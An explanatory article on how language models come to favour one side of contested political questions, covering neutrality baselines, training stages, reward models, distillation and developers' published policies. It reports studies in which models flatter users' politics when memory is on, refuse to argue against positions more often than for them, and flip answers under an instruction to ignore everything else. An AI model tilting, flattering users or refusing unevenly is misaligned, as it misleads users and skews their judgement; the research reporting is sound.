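# How Language Models Lean on Contested Questions, and What That Does to Their Users' Judgement

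## What does it mean for a language model to tilt?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models. People ask them about contested subjects such as abortion, tariffs and immigration, and the answers usually sound neutral. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether the content is neutral too, and they have often found that it favours one side.

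The number of people affected depends on what is counted. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them in October 2026 for information about that autumn's midterm elections. Two in five of that 8% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is roughly 3% of all adults. Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of 1,000 adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% get news from chatbots. Many more people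 read AI text without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in their search results at least sometimes.

### From raw text to assistant

Developers train the model behind a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a very large body of text. A training program compares each prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable next time. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. It can continue a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian one.

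Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Raters then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers can use these choices to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. One version of this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. All of these methods depend on someone's judgement of what makes a good answer, including on political questions.

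The system prompt is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the developer or the company running the product puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Adding one line, such as an instruction to keep opinions on abortion out of the answers, can change what every user gets. This involves no training, and the company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon.

### What counts as a tilt

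A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, because the evidence is unsettled, or both. A tilt is a systematic tendency, visible over many answers, to favour one side of a contested question in content, framing or helpfulness. A single lopsided answer is weak evidence of a tilt, because models choose their words partly by chance and the same question asked twice can get different replies. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

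A tilted answer can consist entirely of true sentences. Here is an invented pair about a city that capped its rents:

> Although builders started fewer flats, the rent cap kept 4,000 tenants in their homes.

> Although the rent cap kept 4,000 tenants in their homes, builders started fewer flats.

The words are the same and so are the facts. A reader who finishes on the tenants will probably think that the cap worked, at a price. A reader who finishes on the builders will probably think that it did damage, with some consolation. One such sentence is harmless. If a model puts the landlords' point last in nine answers out of ten, it has a tilt, and no fact-checker will ever catch it. (Word order is only one of the ways to do this.)

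Factual errors amount to a tilt only when they keep helping the same side. A wrong election date, for example, is wrong for everybody, and a reader can check it against an official page. Users can see when a model refuses to do what they asked, but a pattern of refusals can also be a tilt. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how models' political answers shift with the language of the request, models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times for every time they refused to argue for one. That is unequal treatment, even though opposing a proposal can put a person on the left or on the right.

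Flattery is the hardest to distinguish from a tilt. A flattering model leans towards whatever the user already seems to believe, so it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, whereas a fixed tilt pushes both the same way. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) detected some flattery by sending the same questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a tenth of the normal spread in the slant ratings. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a test that averaged over all those users could miss it, because the shifts towards each party would largely cancel out.

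### Tilted compared with what?

Judging whether an answer is tilted requires a baseline, some idea of what a level answer would look like. At least four baselines are in use, and they do not agree with one another, as a single question can show. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked Americans whether they support raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Suppose a chatbot answers that question with one paragraph for the rise and one against, equal in length and care. It adds that economists disagree about whether any rise reduces employment, and it ends by suggesting $11 as a sensible compromise. This answer is invented, as are the polls, parties and economists in the next four paragraphs.

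*Equal treatment of opposing requests.* A tester sends the model two requests that are identical except that one asks for help arguing for the rise and the other for help arguing against it. The model passes because both essays are equally strong and the original answer gave both sides the same space. The tester needs no view about wages to use this baseline, but a model can be consistent and still express an opinion. Fisher and colleagues, who call a version of this baseline "uniform neutrality", give the example of a system that expresses a similar sentiment about Trump and about Obama, though each reply may still be biased.

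One way to judge tilt is to compare the space an answer gives each view with the share of the public that holds it. If 65 adults in 100 support a $15 minimum wage, an answer that gives half its space to the other 35 fails this test. About two thirds for and one third against would pass. The test also requires deciding whose opinion counts, since another country or another year would give a different ratio.

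One standard treats an answer as neutral if it falls at the midpoint between the parties' positions. If one party wants a minimum wage of $15 and the other would leave it at $7, the neutral answer is $11. But if the first party asks for $19 tomorrow, the midpoint moves to $13, and the same $11 answer now leans towards the second party, even though nobody has learned anything new about wages.

*Expert consensus.* Suppose most labour economists agree that small minimum-wage rises eliminate few jobs, and disagree only about large ones. The answer then fails this test, because it describes them as divided over rises of any size. Economists can estimate how many people would earn more and how many would lose their jobs, but they have no special authority on how many job losses are acceptable in exchange for higher pay for everyone else.

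So the answer passes two tests and fails two, and it is hard to fix because giving supporters two thirds of the space to match the polls would mean opponents no longer get equal treatment. Much of the testing of language models has skipped this problem. Stray and colleagues observe that researchers often score models against the zero point of a political quiz or the distribution of human answers, and that nobody has argued that either is neutral. *Clash of Languages* avoids outside standards by having each model write a text for each side and checking where its supposedly neutral text falls between them. This works as a description, but if the model writes a weak case for one side, the midpoint will be in the wrong place.

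### When balance misleads

Equal space is fair only if there is a real disagreement to report. Stray and colleagues contrast whether to tax carbon with whether the climate is changing. People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about the tax. But an answer that gave half its space to the view that the climate is not changing would mislead readers about the evidence. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", where weak views gain credibility by appearing next to strong ones.

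The usual remedy is to present viewpoints in proportion. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, takes a neutral article to be one that covers all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", doesn't exaggerate fringe views, and doesn't state seriously contested assertions as fact. Somebody still has to decide which views are fringe and which assertions are seriously contested, and the dispute is often about exactly that. Stray and colleagues suggest counting people instead of weighing arguments. If an answer has room for *k* positions in a population of *n*, it should include the position of any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With room for four positions, a group would need at least a quarter of the population.

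By that rule, an answer should include a false belief once enough people hold it. Stray and colleagues accept this, with exceptions such as incitement to violence, because a faction shut out of the discussion may turn against democracy. They also suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes about which sources to trust. The rule is defensible for questions about what to do, but poor for questions about what is true. A careful answer therefore gives a straight statement where the evidence is settled, and several positions where the disagreement is about values or about evidence that is still open. Readers' complaints do not show which kind of question is at issue. One participant in the Stray study objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there were no two sides to consider, although vouchers are one of the clearest values disputes in American politics.

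### Can any answer be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that no AI system can fully achieve it. Valuing neutrality already means endorsing certain values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everybody shares. There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because a moderate view is also a political position. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. And no one could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

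A language model picks up the leanings of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, mostly by accident and sometimes by design. Any remaining tilt in an answer comes from chance in how the model chooses words.

Similar doubts are much older than chatbots. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, the philosopher John Rawls separated neutrality of aim (not setting out to favour any doctrine) from neutrality of effect (not in fact favouring one), and gave up on the second as impossible. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues build on Raz and propose eight approximations. In a single answer, a model can refuse, sidestep the question, set out all reasonable views, or label its answer as leaning one way. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own politics, or come with published documentation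 of its biases. Failing that, a market can offer many models with different leanings. Refusal is safe but useless, and a full set of views can overwhelm the reader. A system also cannot both treat all users alike and mirror each user's politics. Mirroring is close to what the previous pages called flattery, so some people would see it as a defect rather than an approximation of neutrality.

The best reply, from Stray and colleagues, accepts most of this. They agree that it seems impossible for a chatbot to avoid taking any view unless it refuses to answer. They add that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would be a bad one, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. Drawing on the study of mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that this trust can be measured.

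Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, the point of "maximum equal approval". A refusal might have no gap and still not be the neutral answer, because another answer would get more approval from both sides.

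To see whether such answers exist, they took 200 questions on 20 divisive US issues, almost all adapted from Reddit posts, and generated eight answers to each question. Some were the models' ordinary replies, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, one-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and below 0.5 with the other. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

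This answers two of the objections well. The target is no longer a midpoint between policies, so it does not matter that moderation is itself a position, and researchers can use a survey to check success without having to infer anyone's intentions. It does not answer the objection about values. Giving both sides equal weight is a moral choice, and it gives a small minority the same say as a large majority. Stray and colleagues regard this as a merit, but someone who favors the public-opinion baseline would not. The method also has trouble with the issues people feel most strongly about. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when a balanced answer replaced one that took their side.

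The larger problem with equal approval is that both camps can approve of an answer that misinforms them. Stray and colleagues expect partisans to punish misleading arguments from the other side and so push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for future work to test. Until somebody tests it, equal approval is a good standard for questions like the carbon tax but an unproven one for questions like the climate. The impossibility argument rules out an answer that is level by every baseline at once, but it gives no reason to think that all answers are equally tilted, and readers on both sides can feel the difference between 0.69 and 0.47.

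## Where in training does the tilt come from?

For several years the usual answer was the pretraining text. If the web holds more arguments for one side of a dispute than for the other, a base model should learn that imbalance. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces this view through earlier papers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that systems trained on text learn gender and racial associations from its statistical patterns. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) extended the argument to politics, and found that the slant of a model's pretraining text predicted how it behaved on contested topics. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) found that models' answers to opinion surveys tracked the views of the kinds of people whose writing is over-represented on the web.

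The stage that causes the tilt affects how easily developers can fix it. Pretraining is expensive, and developers use much the same web text for it, so many models would share a tilt from that stage and it would be hard to remove. Post-training is cheaper, differs between companies, and can change with every release.

Part of the older view holds up well. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They measured how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in pairs that differ by one word, such as a claim that Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. In OLMo 2 1B, from a family whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then hardly changed through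 the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. The model also tended to prefer whichever wording occurred more often in its training text. Changing the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, shifted a similar small model's overall score by less than 4 percentage points, although its score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

But political opinions differ from stereotypes, which can be simple associations between words that often occur together. A view on tariffs takes an argument, and the same model can argue either side. The evidence that post-training matters is much stronger for opinions than for stereotypes.

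### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent tested the older view by comparing base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. They used seven families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three come from Western developers (Mistral AI in France, Meta and Google in the United States) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). The models are all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

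The test has 79 short scenarios, each about a dispute between two countries, with blanks for the names and 28 pairs of countries to fill them. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error and B calls the incursion deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably, and Bladon and Bent measure the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as its next word.

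A model could appear to favour China in such a test for reasons unrelated to China, such as a tendency to answer "A" whatever the question. Bladon and Bent therefore use two versions of each type of scenario, one with the first-named country as the aggressor and one with it as the defender, and average the results over both orders of the names. They also ask which country acted *more* justifiably and, separately, which acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. If it names China both times, the wording probably explains its answers. Bladon and Bent kept only the scenarios where the answer flipped in this way in at least 70% of the combinations of 14 models and three prompt languages (English, French and Chinese), which left 31 of the 79. A 50% cut-off kept 75 and didn't change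 the direction of the results. The strict filter may still make the preferences look larger than they are, since a scenario on which the models have no consistent leaning is likely to fail it.

They report each preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means no preference. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, or odds of 0.86 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training had multiplied the odds by about 21. The preference was strongest against Japan and the United States and weakest against Indonesia. By topic, it was strongest on sovereignty disputes, but on average it was as large on routine subjects such as trade and maritime boundaries as on politically charged ones.

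The other families moved less. All three Western models shifted away from China in post-training. Among the Chinese ones, Baichuan's and Zhipu's models shifted towards China, like Alibaba's, while 01.AI's Yi shifted slightly away. Only Alibaba's Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, as the other three Chinese chat models finished near even or a little below. Six of the seven families therefore moved in the direction of their maker's country or region, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, either way, one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that also counts the size of each shift gives *p* = 0.032. These results are decent evidence that post-training shifts models, but much weaker evidence that it shifts them towards their maker's country or region.

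The language of the prompt can matter as well. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France by about 4 to 1 in English and favoured it by about 1.6 to 1 in French. These figures are hard to compare because the model often starts its reply with something other than "A" or "B". The two letters together received only 9% of the probability in English, against 60% in French, so the English figure reflects much less of the model's behaviour. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but the average shift was about as large in the base models.

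Bladon and Bent also tested whether Qwen's preference was more than a set phrase about China by replacing the real countries with invented ones. The chat model favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut the preference from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When the model had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the odds at the point of answering fell to about 2.3 to 1, and the letters it finally chose split almost evenly. The 18 to 1 figure therefore describes answers given without reasoning first, and someone who asks Qwen for an explanation will probably see a weaker preference.

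The harder problem is interpreting the base models' scores. A score near zero could mean that a base model has no preference, or that a multiple-choice test fails to reveal one. Base models are bad at multiple choice. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to three base models of similar size and found that each ranked the first option highest at least 94.9% of the time, whatever the question. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, but the bias could still hide a weak preference. Bladon and Bent concede that they can't rule out hidden preferences in base models. They point to Qwen as the best case against the older view, since its base model learned from a great deal of Chinese text and still favoured neither side.

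### What reward models bring with them

Bladon and Bent cannot tell which part of post-training shifted the models' answers, because developers disclose too little about it. The reward model is one candidate. If it scores one side's opinions higher, the assistant will learn to produce them.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle turned the scores into percentages and compared them with how 60 groups of Americans had answered. The models differed a good deal in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be an identical order). The best matches were Southerners and people with less formal education,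 and people at the ideological extremes were among the worst. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made almost no difference.

That profile differs from a left-leaning chatbot's, which is a reason not to attribute the whole tilt to the reward model. The ranking may also arise because a reward model that scores all the options about equally produces a flat spread of percentages, which most resembles the answers of whichever group disagrees most within itself. Most of Elle's data date from 2024, and the models are now old.

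A reward model's opinions come only partly from the people who compared the answers it learned from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some come from the language model it was built on. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model to give scores, and some of what the language model learned earlier remains.

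Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word and word fragment in their vocabulary as the answer. In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons of answers. Across 54 variants of the question, the new study found that Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. When the question was about the *worst* thing ever, the order reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma, before any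 training on comparisons of answers.

They then trained reward models on both, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, and with about 77,000 comparisons it narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together, and both still differed from a version built on Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

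The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this more than a curiosity. In the standard version, the trained assistant's probability for an answer follows

> new probability ∝ base probability × exp(*k* × reward)

where *k* sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love". If the reward model scores the two words equally, the ratio after training is still 2 to 1. But if the developer built the reward model from the same base, it may also score "freedom" higher. Say the difference makes *k* × reward larger by 1. The ratio then becomes 2 × 2.718, or about 5.4 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) The base model's leaning enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the reward.

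So a tilt can appear during post-training but originate in pretraining, and comparing base and chat models would not reveal that origin. It is unclear how far this applies to party politics, since freedom and love are not party positions and one-word answers are very different from an essay on rent control.

### Eleven mixtures, five routes

Liu and colleagues controlled what went into post-training, which neither of these lines of work does. They took 200 survey questions from the Santurkar collection on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave opposing answers. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each to make training examples, and held back the other half to test whether what the model learned would spread to new questions. They did the same for college graduates against people with no more than a high-school education, and for evangelical Protestants against everyone else.

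Liu and colleagues built eleven versions of the training data, varying *p*, the share of examples that carry the first group's answer, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained three base models along five routes, which were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last used balanced data, so that any imbalance came from the final stage.

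To score a trained model, count the questions on which its answer matches the first group's majority (*n*₁) and those on which it matches the second group's (*n*₂). The agreement score is

> Agr(*p*) = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

and 0.5 means that the model sides equally often with both. The amplification score shows whether the model has become more lopsided than its data:

> Amp(*p*) = Agr(*p*) − *p* when *p* is above 0.5
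>
> Amp(*p*) = *p* − Agr(*p*) when *p* is below 0.5

For example, after SFT on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic, Llama gave the Democratic answer to 72% of the questions, so Amp = 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12. After SFT on data with 40% Democratic answers, it gave the Democratic answer to 26%, so Amp = 0.40 − 0.26 = +0.14. In both cases, the majority was larger in the model's answers than in the data.

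Averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups, the amplification scores of Liu and colleagues, in percentage points, come to:

| Route | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Every route amplified the imbalance on the questions that training had covered, and the two that end in GRPO did so least. One of the 45 combinations behind the first column of numbers was negative (Qwen on education, by the last route). On the questions held back from training, the models still moved towards the majority group, but by less than the imbalance in the data, which is why those numbers are negative. Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues diluted the opinions with general material,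 and when they started from chat models instead of base models.

The effect largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then stayed close to the proportions in the data, so a 60% majority remained roughly 60%. That fits what happened to Qwen's preference for China, but reasoning doesn't always reduce a tilt. In Bladon and Bent's test, Google's and Zhipu's models became more hostile to China when they reasoned first.

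### Why the methods behave differently

Much of this follows from what each method optimises. SFT rewards the model for giving each answer the probability it has in the data. If 60% of the examples carry the Democratic answer, the ideal model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, which doesn't amplify the lean. But if researchers record only the most probable answer, that 0.6 counts as a full Democratic answer, and the lean looks amplified. When Liu and colleagues scored all the probabilities instead, amplification fell for every method and fell most for SFT, though it didn't disappear. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on the scoring.

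DPO works on comparisons. In these experiments every comparison set one group's answer against the other's, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) was

> loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Here Δ is how far the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen since DPO began, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a share *p* of the comparisons prefers the Democratic answer, a little calculus puts the lowest average loss at

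> Δ = (1/β) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

with Δ now measured for the Democratic answer. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. With *p* = 0.6 the formula gives Δ = 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by about 58. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but the direction of the pull is plain, and a 60:40 split is enough to produce a very confident partisan.

The same formula shows why balanced data do little to correct a tilted model under DPO. With *p* = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so Δ is zero and DPO's optimum leaves the odds unchanged. Under SFT the target is a probability of one half, wherever the model started. Liu and colleagues found this contrast when they trained eleven versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to bring each back to even. A second round of SFT succeeded for all eleven, with data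 that were between 40% and 60% Democratic. Balanced DPO left them close to where they had been, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

GRPO has a different weakness, because it trains the model only on differences among its own answers, eight per question in these experiments. If all eight choose the same option, their scores are practically the same and the model learns nothing from them. If a model gives the opposing answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of sets of eight answers will include it (1 − 0.99⁸), so GRPO has little chance to weaken a strong preference. For some of the starting versions, routes that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of data. When DPO came first and GRPO last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions and 8 of the 11 OLMo versions never returned to balance.

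The route that ends with DPO and then GRPO amplified least, but it also changed the model's existing preferences least, so its low score in the table seems to come from preserving those preferences. GRPO's objective doesn't favour a 60:40 split either, since always giving the majority's answer earns the highest average reward.

Two finished models with the same score on an ordinary test can also differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore everything else and give the other party's answer. Among models that were neutral after SFT and Democratic after a second stage of training, 39% of the Democratic answers flipped. Among models that the second stage had turned from Republican to Democratic, only 2% did. But when the researchers halved the changes made in the second stage, the pattern reversed, and 13% flipped in the first group and 59% in the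 second.

Tilts can also pass from one model to another through distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. Liu and colleagues gave tilted Llama models 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering school arithmetic, general knowledge and common-sense sentence completion, and trained three smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion. In every combination, small models trained on the answers of a teacher model tilted towards one group sided with that group more than those whose teacher was tilted the opposite way. Some of the small models came from other developers' families, so a company could pick up a rival's tilt by training on its model's answers to arithmetic questions. The teachers were strongly tilted, however, and a milder tilt might have a smaller effect.

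### How a weak lean becomes a strong one

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined training data directly, including the data from every main stage of OLMo 3 except the last, which is mostly mathematics and code. They had language models sort large samples of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. OLMo 3's pretraining data had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 6.28 in its SFT data and 4.46 in its DPO data. Political documents were rarer in post-training, at about 2.5% compared with 6% in pretraining. The sorting models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

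They also measured the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. Because base models answer erratically, they put each of 239 statements to a model 2,160 times, in 72 wordings. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but less firmly. The correlation between the positions in the data and the model's own rose only slightly, from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after SFT.

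Those correlations can't settle whether the older view is right, though they appear to support it. Ceron and colleagues found that different developers' pretraining datasets express nearly the same positions (a correlation of 0.96), and that the post-training data lean the same way. When all the possible causes agree, a high correlation with one of them does not show which one caused the model's tilt. Ceron and colleagues also did not change the data to see whether the model's positions would change.

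Liu and colleagues did change the data, and their results suggest what an imbalance like OLMo's could do. A ratio of 6.28 to 1 means that 86% of the political documents in the SFT data lean left. In the education experiment, SFT on an 80% majority produced a model that sided with that group 97% of the time. A left-leaning document differs from a survey answer, so the figures don't transfer directly. Still, a base model with a mild lean could plausibly come out of post-training with a firm one, even if no one at the company intended it.

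*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through post-training and attributed them mainly to SFT. In widely used preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values, so training on them mostly reinforces what the model learned in SFT. Preference training could override those values when the pairs were built to contrast sharply. The effect of preference training also depended on the pairs in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026). In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a preference for harmless options was flat through SFT and jumped at the DPO stage. It never appeared in the sister model built for reasoning, which went through the same stages. The Instruct pairs ranked how an assistant behaves in conversation, while the reasoning model's pairs ranked the quality of reasoning.

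DPO therefore shifts a model's value only when the paired responses differ on that value. In the mixture experiments, every pair set one group's opinion directly against the other's. Ordinary preference data rarely do that, so ordinary DPO probably causes less political tilt than the table suggests.

Bladon and Bent's finding that base models are neutral is harder to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' finding that they lean. The difference in method may explain some of this, since thousands of repeated questions can detect a lean that a single forced choice would miss. The difference in subject may explain more. English-language web text leans fairly consistently on welfare and the environment, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so on a border skirmish between Indonesia and Venezuela. On party politics, the evidence suggests that pretraining sets the direction of the lean and post-training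 largely determines its strength. On rivalries between countries, post-training may set the direction as well. Developers may or may not intend this. They can aim for particular traits through character training, or for equal treatment of opposing requests through Political Consistency Training, but a country preference could equally be a side effect of training for helpfulness or safety.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. Ceron and colleagues studied three model families, but could follow the data from pretraining into post-training only for OLMo 3. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their base models or training data, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on the chatbots most people use.

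## What do developers and governments want models to do?

Developers publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about the data they train them on. Nearly all of them promise balance on political questions, but they mean different things by it. Two governments have added demands of their own.

### Written traits at Anthropic

Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviours this involves. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should set out several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Its description of a view should pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means that people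 who hold the view would recognise and support the description.

Anthropic pursues this partly through character training. The company writes short descriptions of traits in Claude's voice and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them better. In one of these descriptions, Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". *Claude's Character*, a 2024 Anthropic post, describes the steps. Claude invents messages that a user might send about a trait, writes several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then trains a preference model, a kind of reward model, on those rankings.

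The method is cheap because no human rater has to compare the answers. But the reward then depends on Claude's own sense of what sounds neither conservative nor liberal. If that sense is slightly off centre, the training could preserve the error, much as a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built on. Anthropic calls character training experimental and regularly revises the traits.

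The published traits are not fully consistent. In one, Claude declines to write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But the best case for a viewpoint is the sort of text that alters views, so what this rules out depends heavily on the word "unduly". In another, Claude holds that it isn't its place to push people to challenge their perspectives, which is awkward when a perspective rests on a factual mistake. Training on all the traits at once produces some compromise between them that nobody has written down.

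Anthropic also puts the desired behaviours into the system prompt, the standing instructions for Claude.ai. It says this can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method", and that answers may still depart from the list. These instructions cover only Anthropic's own platforms. A company that builds a product on Claude can configure it to reflect the company's own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

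Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sits above both layers. It describes in detail the values the company intends Claude to have, and all other training and guidance should agree with it. Anthropic concedes in the document that Claude may not always live up to it. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, Anthropic explained that equal treatment of political viewpoints is a principle of the constitution, that character training builds this principle into the model, and that system prompts reinforce it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in a 2025 statement for Anthropic that no model from any provider "is fully politically balanced in every reply".

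### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec, a long public document of rules and worked examples. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

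On contested topics, the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers have to ask explicitly, and the model should not infer the request from what it thinks they want to hear. This matters more now because a new section explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to work out people's preferences. ChatGPT may infer from memory that a user likes short answers, but not that she would like conservative ones. The rule forbids the sort of small shift towards users' own parties that the Algorithms+Elections Project measured with memory switched on.

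The rule predates the reorganisation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, already distinguished tone, which the model can adjust on a hint, from truthfulness and objectivity, which it can relax only on explicit instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. That is a weakness for politics, because the hard cases are the ones people argue about.

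OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, goes into detail. It sorts questions by type:

- On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance.
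- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

When several views are worth presenting, OpenAI wants its models to give the strongest arguments for each and to divide their attention according to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". But a false belief can be widely accepted, and OpenAI doesn't say whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

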